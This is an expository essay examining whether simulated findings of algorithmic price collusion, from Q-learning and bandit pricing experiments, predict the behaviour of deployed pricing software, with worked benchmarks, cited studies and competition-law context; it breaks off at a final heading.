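# Do laboratory findings of algorithmic collusion predict how deployed pricing systems behave?

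## The question and the measures it needs

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend prices. Airlines and hotels have used it for decades, and it has since spread to online marketplaces and gasoline stations. Some programs apply a fixed rule, such as pricing a cent below the cheapest rival. Others learn by trial and error which prices are profitable. Economists and competition lawyers use the term "algorithmic collusion" for the possibility that competing sellers' programs end up keeping prices high together, perhaps without anyone intending it.

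Much of the concern comes from simulations. In the best known, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two learning programs set prices against each other many thousands of times. Prices settled well above the competitive level, although nobody had told the programs to collude and they could not communicate. The researchers could also see each program's entire strategy, including the price it would set after any pair of prices in the previous round.

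Nobody has published anything comparable for a learning program that sets prices in a real market. Firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's main competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists the evidence so far as theory, experiments, simulations and a few field studies, with "no overall consensus" among researchers. Researchers therefore have detailed knowledge of simulated pricing programs but only patchy knowledge of deployed ones. Whether the simulations can fill that gap depends on what they measure.

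### Two sellers, two benchmark prices

When two sellers of similar but not identical products each set a price once, at the same moment, a lower price wins customers from the rival but earns less on each sale. The competitive price, or one-shot Nash equilibrium, is the one at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price, given what the other charges. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, whatever caused it.

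Most of the simulations use the same small market, or a close relative of it. Each product costs 1 to make, in arbitrary units of money. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing, and a standard "logit" formula gives the share of buyers who choose seller 1:

$$s_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

Here 2 stands for the quality of each product, and 0.25 for how different the products look to buyers. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) notes that without this option the monopoly price would have no upper limit, because buyers would have to buy one of the products at any price.

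The competitive price in this market is 1.4729 and the monopoly price is 1.9250. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports the same prices for the same set-up. The formula then gives the shares and profits below. In the last two rows, one seller stays at the monopoly price and the other undercuts it by the most profitable amount.

| Situation | Price | Share of buyers | Profit per period |
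|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller, both at the competitive price | 1.47 | 47% | 0.223 |
| Each seller, both at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 36% | 0.337 |
| The seller that undercuts | 1.66 | 62% | 0.412 |
| The rival that stays at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 22% | 0.201 |

Even the competitive price is 47 percent above cost, the same margin that Calvano and colleagues report. Sellers whose products differ a little have some power over price without any coordination, and competition pushes the price down to cost only when the products are perfect substitutes. A wide margin in a real market is therefore not a sign of collusion by itself. It first has to be compared with an estimate of what the margin would have been under competition.

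### Why high prices can last

If the two sellers met only once, the monopoly price would not hold, because either could earn a profit of 0.412 by undercutting the other at 1.66. Both sellers would see this, and the price would fall to 1.47.

Repetition changes the sum. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price as long as the other does, and return to the competitive price for good after any undercutting. A seller that undercuts now gains 0.075 once and loses 0.114 in every later period. Whether that is worth doing depends on the discount factor, usually written δ: the weight a seller gives to a unit of profit next period relative to one today. Staying at the monopoly price is worth 0.337/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 0.412 + δ × 0.223/(1 − δ). The two are equal when

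δ = (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.40

Above that threshold, a firm earns more by keeping to the collusive price than by undercutting it. Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold at about 40 percent. They run their main experiment at a discount factor of δ = 0.95, where keeping to the collusive price is worth about 6.7 and undercutting about 4.6. At δ = 0.35, undercutting is worth more.

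A "period" in these models has no fixed length in calendar time, which is one reason software could matter. A firm that reprices once a year may discount next period's profit noticeably, while one that reprices every hour has almost no reason to. If a rival responds within the hour, a firm that undercuts it also has very little time to profit from the lower price.

Economists call a strategy a reward-punishment scheme if it keeps prices high while rivals do the same and cuts them after a rival undercuts. The price cut is the punishment, and it can be temporary. High prices sustained by such a scheme are tacit collusion if there is no agreement or communication between the firms, and explicit collusion if there is an agreement.

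The theory shows that patient sellers *can* sustain high prices, but not that they will, or at what level, since a range of prices between 1.47 and 1.92 can be sustained in the same way. Klein (2020), in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, relays a joke by the economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis whose point is that speed alone does not help two neural networks choose among a continuum of possible equilibria. Fast software is good at detecting and punishing price cuts, but sellers must also find a common price to defend without communicating. The simulations are interesting mainly because they test whether algorithms can find one by trial and error.

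### The profit-gain index

To compare results, researchers need a scale. The usual one is the profit-gain index:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 when sellers earn what competition would give them and 1 when they earn what a monopolist would. In the market above, sellers who each earn 0.32 per period score

(0.32 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.097 / 0.114 ≈ 0.85

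which is also the average that Calvano and colleagues report for their main experiment.

A profit gain of 85 percent does not require prices 85 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, because profit changes little with price near the monopoly price. For example, two sellers who both charge about 1.77 earn 0.32 each, although 1.77 is only about two thirds of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. Some papers measure the price gap instead. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports a mean price of 1.6461, or 38 percent of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price. If both sellers charged exactly that, the profit-gain index would be about 0.57. Because the two measures give quite different numbers for the same behaviour, it is easy to make mistakes when comparing papers.

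The zero point is also slightly imprecise. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' study choose from 15 prices, none of which is exactly the competitive price, so sellers that compete as hard as those prices allow can score anywhere from −0.02 to 0.12. A score of 0.10 in this set-up is therefore almost no evidence of collusion.

The larger difficulty is that the index needs both benchmark profits. In a simulation, researchers can calculate them because they set the costs and the demand formula. For real shops, they have to estimate them, and an error in estimated demand shifts both benchmarks.

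### High prices, their cause, and collusion

Discussions of algorithmic collusion often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that prices are above the competitive level, that software caused this, and that it did so through collusion.

To show that prices are supracompetitive, a researcher needs a credible estimate of the competitive price. To show that software caused them, the researcher also needs an estimate of what prices would have been in the same market without it, because demand and costs also move prices and firms do not adopt software at random. Competition law has a similar requirement. *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement* (Nachbar, 2026) argues that enforcers need to show a causal link between particular conduct and a change in competition, though they need not measure how competitive the whole market is.

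Evidence of collusion must show the reward-punishment scheme as well as high prices. Calvano and colleagues write that, for economists, collusion "is not simply a synonym of high prices". Software can also arrive at high prices by mistake, without any firm punishing another. For example, a program that leaves rivals out of its estimate of demand may underestimate how readily its customers would switch. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies errors of this kind.

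Some apparent disagreements shrink once the claims are separated. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a simulation paper on language models, calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "now substantial". A person could accept both this and the CMA's "no overall consensus", because the paper's sentence is about cause and effect, while the CMA was writing about research on algorithmic collusion as a whole. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026), which simulates sellers of access to AI models, is appropriately cautious. It finds that buyers do worse on average than at the competitive benchmark, but states that this does not prove strategic collusion or any effect among real providers.

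### Agreement and conduct

Lawyers and economists mean different things by "collusion". *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes tacit collusion as the ability of a few large sellers to coordinate on higher prices without an explicit agreement. Buyers pay the same whether or not there was an agreement, so economists look at how each seller responds when another cuts its price, while a court in a price-fixing case looks for an agreement.

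Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, but the U.S. Supreme Court (1993), in a dispute between cigarette makers, described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on hotel-room prices in Atlantic City, restates the consequence that parallel pricing alone is not enough to prove an agreement. Plaintiffs who lack direct evidence must also show "plus factors", such as signs that a firm acted against its own interest in a way that makes sense only if the others were doing the same. The two federal antitrust agencies, the FTC and DOJ (2024), had told the trial court in that case that no rule requires proof that the competitors communicated directly.

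The law leaves tacit collusion alone partly for practical reasons. Klein quotes the judge Stephen Breyer, who thought it nearly impossible to order a firm to set prices without considering how its rivals will react. Klein replies that software weakens this objection, because an investigator can in principle inspect a program's strategy but cannot inspect a sales manager's in the same way.

Scholars disagree about whether the law prohibits collusion that programs learn on their own. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, concludes that it does not violate Section 1 and proposes a way to make it unlawful. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that existing law already covers it, because the assumptions that excuse tacit collusion among people do not hold for algorithms. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit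 Collusion*, examines the corresponding gap in Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty. In Britain, the CMA says it can use a market investigation to remedy coordination without deciding whether any understanding was tacit or explicit.

Court records are therefore an unreliable guide to whether the laboratory results hold in real markets. In 2015 and 2016 American and British authorities caught online poster sellers who had agreed on prices by e-mail and then used simple pricing software to carry out the agreement. The agreement was plainly illegal, but the case has no bearing on whether programs learn to collude by themselves. Conversely, two programs could behave exactly like those of Calvano and colleagues for years without giving a court anything to rule on. As Klein says, the small number of cases does not prove that nothing is happening.

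### What it would mean for the laboratory to predict the market

Calvano and colleagues ask for more research on the external validity of their findings, meaning how far a result from one setting holds in another. A simulated result could carry over to real markets in its direction, its size, the conditions under which it appears, or its mechanism, and it might well do so in one of these respects but not the others.

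The least demanding prediction is directional: prices rise when competing sellers adopt pricing software. This could be wrong, because software lowers the cost of managing prices and may help new sellers enter, which should push prices down. Better demand forecasts can also make undercutting more tempting when buyers would pay most, a finding by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker that the Third Circuit cites as a counterweight. But several explanations other than learned collusion also imply higher prices, so a correct direction is only modest evidence for the simulations.

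Predicting the size of a price increase requires a simulation with realistic costs and demand, because an index of 0.85 does not correspond to any fixed percentage increase. In the standard simulated market, the monopoly price is about 31 percent above the competitive price. In a market where buyers can easily do without the product, the gap might be a small fraction of that, and full collusion would then cost them little.

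The conditions under which prices rise in the simulations may prove more useful than the size of the rise. The simulated profit gain shrinks as more sellers join, and it nearly vanishes when the programs keep no memory of past prices and so cannot punish a rival's price cut. Field researchers can look for the same pattern. If prices rose as much among twenty sellers as between two, that would count against the simulated explanation, even though the simulations had correctly predicted a rise.

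Mechanism is the hardest measure to check from outside because it concerns why prices are high. In a simulation, the experimenter can force one program to cut its price and watch whether the other retaliates. The mechanism affects what to expect from the next generation of software. If programs overcharge because they learn badly, they earn less than they could, and Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that fall far short. Better software would then bring prices down. If programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts, better software could make those prices harder to bring down.

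## What the Q-learning experiments found

Much of the simulated evidence comes from programs that use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins proposed in his 1989 doctoral thesis. A Q-learning program starts with no model of demand or information about its rivals. It tries prices, observes the profits and gradually fills in a table of what each price is worth. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, set such programs against each other in a market where sellers choose quantities. The programs learned to collude partially, even when they had no way to punish each other. Calvano and colleagues later applied the method to price setting.

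### How the algorithm works

The "state" is the information on which the program bases its price. In the main experiment, it is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. Each seller has 15 possible prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. For each state, the program stores 15 numbers, one for each price it could charge next, in a table of 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, written Q(s, p), estimates the total discounted profit from charging price p in state s and then choosing the price with the highest estimate in every later period.

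In each period the program looks up the current state and usually charges the price with the highest estimate, though sometimes it picks one at random. It then observes its profit π and the new state s′, and revises the single cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far one new observation moves the old estimate. The new observation, in square brackets, is this period's profit plus the discount factor δ times the value of the best cell in the next state.

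For example, suppose that both sellers charged 1.78 last period. The table puts the value of staying at 1.78 at 6.45, which is what a profit of 0.322 in every period is worth when δ is 0.95. It puts the value of undercutting at 1.66 slightly higher, at 6.50, so the program undercuts. The rival stays at 1.78 and the program earns 0.350, more than it would have earned by staying. But suppose the best cell in the new state stands at only 6.00, because in the past the rival has answered low prices with low prices. With α = 0.15, the revised estimate is

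0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.350 + 0.95 × 6.00) ≈ 6.43

Undercutting now has a lower estimated value than keeping the same price, so the next time both sellers have charged 1.78, the program will charge 1.78 again. The price cut raised profit immediately, but its estimated value fell because lower profits tend to follow. A program can learn the cost of retaliation this way even though nothing in the formula refers to rivals or collusion.

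The program's estimates depend on its experience, so it has to explore. Calvano and colleagues reduce exploration over time by setting the chance of a random price in period t to $e^{-\beta t}$. With β = 0.000004, the value they use for most of their analysis, the share of prices chosen at random falls from 100 percent at the start to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million. The program visits each cell about 20 times through random choice alone.

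A lone Q-learning program in a stationary environment will, under mild conditions, eventually find the best strategy. Two programs that learn at the same time have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the other's environment. Researchers can't tell from theory whether the programs will settle on stable strategies, or which ones, so they have had to run experiments to find out.

### Prices, profits and changed conditions

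Calvano and colleagues used the logit market described earlier and spaced the 15 prices evenly between 1.43, just below the competitive price, and 1.97, just above the monopoly price. They tried 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25, combined each with 100 rates at which exploration faded, and ran 1,000 sessions per experiment. A session ended once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, or after a billion periods. Nearly all sessions settled, typically after several hundred thousand periods or more.

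The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across the grid of settings, so the result does not depend on one favorable choice of parameters. The 85 percent quoted earlier comes from one point on that grid, with α = 0.15. At that point, about half the sessions ended with each program playing a best response to the other's strategy. By the study's measure, imperfect responses reduced the programs' profit by only 0.2 percent on average.

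The programs also came close to competing when, in theory, they should. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, too low to support the monopoly price, the profit gain dropped to 16 percent, hardly more than the 12 percent that the spacing of the prices can produce by itself. The gain rose slightly again at still lower discount factors, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues think this happens because the discount factor also affects how fast the programs overwrite what they have learned.

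They then changed the market in one respect at a time:

| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, moderately | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, more strongly | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
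| Products are perfect substitutes | above 77% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

The fall with three and four sellers is partly because the algorithms learned less well. The table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. With more exploration, three sellers reached about 75 percent. When costs differed, the less efficient seller took a disproportionate share of the gain, which kept joint profit below its maximum.

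Random entry and exit weakened collusion the most. Even though the outside seller stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 periods at a time on average, retaliation became mild and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. This is relevant to online marketplaces, where sellers come and go.

The size of the effect also depends on details of the simulation that have no obvious counterpart in a real market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the experiment with a fixed training length of two million periods. The average price was 64 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level when sellers had 15 prices to choose from, but only 24 percent when they had 100. In the standard market, two sellers who both charged the 100-price average would have a profit gain of roughly 37 percent, about half of what Calvano and colleagues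 report for 100 prices. Prices stayed above the competitive level in both studies, but I would not apply either number to a real market, where sellers can usually price to the cent.

### The forced-deviation test

To find out why neither program undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues let a pair settle, then forced one program to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other program followed its learned strategy throughout, and the first returned to its own in the next period. The researchers tracked both prices until they recovered.

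In the sessions where both programs had settled at 1.78, the rival lowered its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, one period after the forced cut. The program that had made the cut also priced low, on average just above its rival. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

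The researchers repeated the exercise for every possible price cut and found that the size of the cut had little effect on the rival's next price, which was about the same whether the first program dropped from 1.78 to 1.74 or to 1.43. After the small cut, both programs therefore went well below 1.74. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would overshoot like this, whereas a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would not.

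Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern in 1,013 of the 1,024 new pairs of algorithms they trained. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival's price also fell. But they dispute that this fall is a punishment, partly because a forced price increase sets off the same response.

### Sellers who take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, each using its rival's current price as an input. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, and all buyers go to the cheaper seller. Prices run from 0 to 1. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per period.

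The state is now just the rival's current price, so with seven possible prices the table has only 49 cells. Each price stays in force for two periods, so the update includes the profit from both, and the square bracket becomes π + δπ′ + δ² max Q, where π′ is the profit after the rival has moved.

With seven prices, Klein classes 667 of 1,000 runs as collusive equilibria, meaning that profits exceeded the competitive benchmark and neither program could improve on its strategy given the other's. In 241 of those runs, both programs charged the monopoly price. The benchmark is 0.061 per period, the profit from the most competitive price cycle that theory allows when sellers take turns setting prices. It is stricter than a benchmark based on the one-shot competitive price, at which sellers of identical products earn little or nothing.

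With a finer grid of 25 prices, equilibria almost disappeared and cycles replaced most of the fixed prices. The programs undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped to a high price, and then the decline began again. Economists call these Edgeworth cycles, and they resemble price movements in many gasoline markets. In the simulations, the same program always made the costly jump, while its rival waited and earned more. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, even though an observer could easily take the constant undercutting for vigorous competition.

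### What the averages hide

Klein also ran a forced-deviation test on the 241 monopoly-price runs. On average, prices fell after the cut and returned gradually. In each run, however, the price jumped straight back to the monopoly level after a few periods. The average recovery was gradual only because the jumps came at different times.

Siegieda's *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* finds four different outcomes that the average profit conceals. The paper repeats the seven-price experiment 1,000 times with the same settings and sorts the runs by the averages of the lower and the higher price over the last 50,000 periods. The average profit is 0.109 per seller, about three quarters of the way from the benchmark to the monopoly profit. The first column of figures below gives the share of runs with each outcome, and the other two give the results when one program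 has less or more memory than its rival.

| Where prices settled | Both remember one period | One remembers nothing | One remembers two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Fixed at 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Fixed at 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Fixed at 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Cycles | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |

In the original set-up, the mean price across all runs is about 0.42, which no seller can charge because the nearest available prices are 1/3 and 1/2. The most common outcome is a fixed price well below the monopoly level, though a few pairs of sellers settle above it.

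All buyers in this market go to the cheaper seller, whose price averages 0.30 during the cycles, so they pay slightly less than in the markets that settle at 1/3. Siegieda regards the cycles as severely harmful because the average of the two sellers' prices, which includes the higher price that no buyer pays, is close to the monopoly price.

A small change in one program's memory greatly changes the distribution of outcomes. If one program has no memory, three quarters of the runs settle at 1/6, where profits barely exceed the benchmark, but if its memory covers two periods, the monopoly price becomes the most common outcome. Predicting a real market would require this kind of detail about both sellers' software.

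Results also vary in the simultaneous-move experiments, though less. When the two programs in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment settled on a common price, it ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. The profit gain had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between sessions. Running 1,000 sessions pins down the average gain to within about one point, but the gain in a single market can be much further from that average, partly because it depends on which prices the programs happened to try early on.

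A forecast for one market should therefore be a range of outcomes with rough probabilities. Researchers studying several hundred local markets in the field can reasonably compare the average across those markets with the simulated average. But if a regulator investigating two particular sellers found their prices far from the simulated average, that would neither confirm nor refute the simulations.

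### Predictions that field data can check

The experiments imply several patterns that researchers could look for without seeing any firm's code.

1. Prices rise mainly when competing sellers all use learning software. With two sellers, most of the rise should follow the second adoption. A seller with no rivals has nobody to collude with, so any change in its prices must have another cause. This prediction is the shakiest of the five, because a single learner can be enough if its rival follows a suitable rule. Xu (2026), in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, paired one Q-learning program with a repricer that always charged one step less. The learner raised its price to the monopoly level and the repricer followed it up, for profit gains of 84 and 115 percent. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*,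 also found that a fixed rule can lead a learner to cooperate fully. The prediction is safest where the remaining seller seldom reacts to its rival's prices.

2. The rise comes after a delay and builds gradually. In the simulations, profits began to exceed what random exploration alone would produce long before the programs had settled, but the early gains were modest. Prices should look erratic at first and then drift upwards. A sudden, permanent jump on the day of adoption would point to a fixed rule or a management decision. The experiments do not give the delay in weeks or months, and it should be shorter for faster learners, such as the neural-network programs that outpaced Q-learning in some runs of *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026).

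3. The effect shrinks as sellers are added, but does not vanish at three or four. To compare its results with the simulated 85, 64 and 56 percent, a field study needs separate profit benchmarks for each market size. Repricers can blur the pattern: Wang and colleagues found that simple rules could raise prices with as many as five sellers.

4. Rivals answer a price cut with a sharp, temporary cut of their own. The best test is a cut that has nothing to do with market conditions, such as a data-entry error. Ordinary competitors may match a cut too, so the telling signs are that the response is about as large after a small cut as after a big one, and that both prices return within a few rounds. Calvano and colleagues did not test markets where one seller's costs or demand change persistently, and there a rival may be unable to tell a cost saving from an attempt to undercut.

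5. Replacing one seller's software disrupts high prices for a while. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the average profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, with exploration switched off. In a real market, prices should therefore dip after a seller changes to a different learning program and climb again if both programs keep learning.

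## Checking whether a high simulated price is collusion

When two programs settle at 1.78 in the standard market, each may be keeping its price up because its rival would retaliate against a cut, or neither may have learned that undercutting is profitable. Prices and profits look the same in both cases. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious in *Algorithmic collusion*.

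Several research groups have produced high prices in simulations where collusion is impossible. In some, the programs have no memory, so they cannot punish a rival for cutting its price. In others, the programs put no weight on future profit, so the prospect of punishment does not affect their prices.

### Mistaken estimates that persist

A Q-learning program revises its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. If undercutting goes badly a few times and the program then stops exploring, the low estimate stays in the table.

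*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) analyses this problem with two memoryless programs that choose between cooperating and competing. At some point, cooperating may happen to have the higher estimated value for both programs. If exploration then fades too quickly, they never learn to compete, though they would with constant exploration and unlimited time. In a simulated market where sellers choose quantities, the programs also cooperated less when their final exploration rate was 10 percent than when it was 1 or 0.1 percent. *Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2020) had reached the same diagnosis in simulations of battery operators.

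But more exploration does not always lower prices. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment with three sellers, it raised the profit gain, so too little exploration can't fully explain the high prices in that market.

What a program learns from each period matters as well. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated two sellers of an identical product that costs 2 to make. Buyers pay up to 10 and go to the cheaper seller. The programs have no memory and maximise current profit only, so the competitive price is one or two steps above cost, at 2.03 or 2.13. All estimates start above the highest possible profit, which leads the programs to try one price after another. The researchers ran each of three updating rules 100 times:

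| What the program updates after each period | Median final price | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 | 5.06 to 10 |
| Every price, using the profit it would have earned | 2.13 | 2.13 in every run |
| Other prices too, using only the fact that demand slopes down | 2.13 | 2.03 to 3.84 |

Under the first rule, prices settle more or less by accident. In one run, the programs' profit estimates fell for more than a thousand periods as they tried different prices. Both programs then repeatedly chose the same price, 8.89, and split the market. Each earned about 3.4, more than its estimate for any other price, so neither changed its price again. Either could have earned about 6.8 by pricing one step lower, but its estimate for that price reflected earlier periods in which the rival had charged that price or less.

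The third rule needs very little information. A seller that sold nothing at a price of 8 would also have sold nothing at 9, so the program can lower its estimates of what all the higher prices would earn at once. In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2022), Asker and colleagues point out that even a shopkeeper would draw this inference, and they expect sophisticated pricing software to draw it too.

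The longer paper also varies the number of sellers. Under the first rule, prices ended above the competitive level in every run with two sellers and in 71.5 percent of runs with three, but almost never with ten. The profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' simulations also falls as the number of sellers rises, so a field study could not use this pattern to tell punishment from poor learning. When Asker and colleagues gave the programs memory and a stake in future profit, prices under the second rule stayed above the competitive level, though well below those under the first. Punishment may account for part of that excess over the competitive level.

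### Learners that fall into step

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how two programs can keep making the same mistake at the same time. In its example, two players each have $2 and choose whether to keep it or invest it in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g and split equally between them. If g is 1.8, each player gets $3.60 when both invest and $2 when both keep their money. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money pays 20 cents more whatever the other player does.

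Two memoryless Q-learning programs nevertheless invest most of the time. While both invest, a program that occasionally tries keeping the money earns $3.80, so its estimate of what keeping earns rises. Eventually one program switches to keeping, and the other soon follows because investing alone pays badly. Both then earn only $2, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly because they update them in nearly every round. They seldom try investing, so their estimates for it stay close to what it earned when both invested. Both programs therefore go back to investing, and the cycle repeats.

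Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It looks like cooperation with occasional lapses and punishment, but neither program has any record of what the other did. For programs that start with identical estimates, the pattern can persist whenever the exploration rate is below

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

This threshold is about 18 percent when g is 1.2 and 67 percent when g is 1.8. A firm is unlikely to set two thirds of its prices at random, so more exploration is not much of a practical remedy when cooperation is very profitable. Updating the estimates for both actions at the same rate removes the coupling. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling can also sustain high prices in the kind of market that Asker and colleagues simulated.

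### Price tests that rise and fall together

Many pricing programs leave rivals out entirely. They treat each possible price as a slot machine with an unknown payout, a set-up that computer scientists call a multi-armed bandit. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied a common bandit method, the upper confidence bound. In its simplest form, the program gives each price a score and charges the price with the highest:

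$$\text{average profit so far}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

Here t is the current period and n is the number of times the program has charged that price. The second term favors prices the program has charged only a few times.

For a seller with no rivals, this method reliably finds the best price. With two sellers, trouble starts if their tests coincide. Suppose production costs nothing and each seller's demand is

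$$q = 0.48 - 0.9\,p + 0.6\,r$$

where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. Starting from 0.40, a seller tests a price of 0.50:

| Test | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.144 |
| One seller raises its price to 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| Both raise their prices to 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.165 |

A seller that tests the increase alone loses 0.09 units and some profit. If its rival happens to test the same increase at the same time, it loses only 0.03 units and its profit rises. A program that records only its own price and sales would then estimate that demand falls by 0.3 units for each unit of price, when the true figure is 0.9. The best price on that estimated demand curve, q = 0.48 − 0.3p, is 0.80, which is the monopoly price.

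The effect is smaller when the price changes only partly coincide. If the rival's price moved by only half as much in each test, the apparent slope would be 0.6 and both sellers would settle at about 0.53.

Either seller could raise its profit by a third, from 0.192 to 0.256, by cutting its price to 0.53 while its rival stayed at 0.80. Both stay at 0.80 because their programs have almost no data on what happens when only one price changes, not because either seller enforces that price.

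The tests coincide because the programs are alike and do not choose prices at random. Hansen and colleagues prove this for a case with two possible prices and no random variation in demand. Each program tries both prices once in the first two periods. After that, the programs have identical records and make identical choices, and the share of periods in which they charge the low price shrinks toward zero. Random variation in demand makes the records differ, so the tests no longer coincide. In simulations with 91 prices, sellers reached the monopoly price when demand was steady and the competitive price when it was noisy. Programs that chose 1 percent of their prices at random priced competitively at every noise level.

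### The punishment audit

All these mechanisms operate in markets where punishment is impossible, but Calvano and colleagues' main experiment allows it, and their forced-deviation test seemed to show it happening. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined whether the rival's response in that experiment deters deviation. They switched off learning in their 1,024 trained pairs of programs, which left each program as a fixed table with one price for each of the 225 possible situations. They could then calculate what would follow any price, including prices the pair never charged in normal play.

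They first forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and both prices then recovered. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had also found price wars after one program raised its price. Some of their programs settled on outcomes that were worse for the sellers than competition, and penalised departures from them.

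The recovery is also weak evidence of a deliberate return to collusion. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two tables lead back to the same price or cycle from all 225 situations, so prices in those pairs would have recovered after any disturbance. Training still made a difference, since trained pairs returned 99 percent of the time, while pairs of randomly filled tables returned only 70 percent of the time and took nearly three times as long.

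The researchers also matched the trained programs with a scripted rival that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut it and lost the high price. The researchers wrote two proper punishment rules by hand and both worked, which shows that the tables were large enough to hold one.

The profit calculations are the most direct evidence on deterrence. When a seller was forced to cut its price once before returning to its learned strategy, the cut reduced its profit in 92 percent of pairs, which agrees with Calvano and colleagues. But a seller that undercuts can also choose its later prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each rival, with the rival's strategy held fixed, and found that it raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent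 on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already earning as much as they could against their rival.

A single price cut can lose money even when a longer plan would gain, because the program's table is unreliable away from its usual prices. As exploration fades, the programs keep revisiting the same few situations, and the rest of the table stays close to its starting values. After a forced cut, the program resumes following those poor entries. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices survive because neither program ever tries the better plan.

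The 17.5 percent gain assumes a rival that has stopped learning, and one that kept learning might respond differently to repeated undercutting. When the researchers trained five pairs to Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 percent, so longer training may remove some of the error. We also can't tell from the gain where prices would end up if one seller followed the better plan. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) found some Q-learning strategies against which even the best response left both sellers with high profits. The paper found no credible threats, meaning punishments that would be worth carrying out, in any of its trained pairs.

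### How far the defense of genuine collusion succeeds

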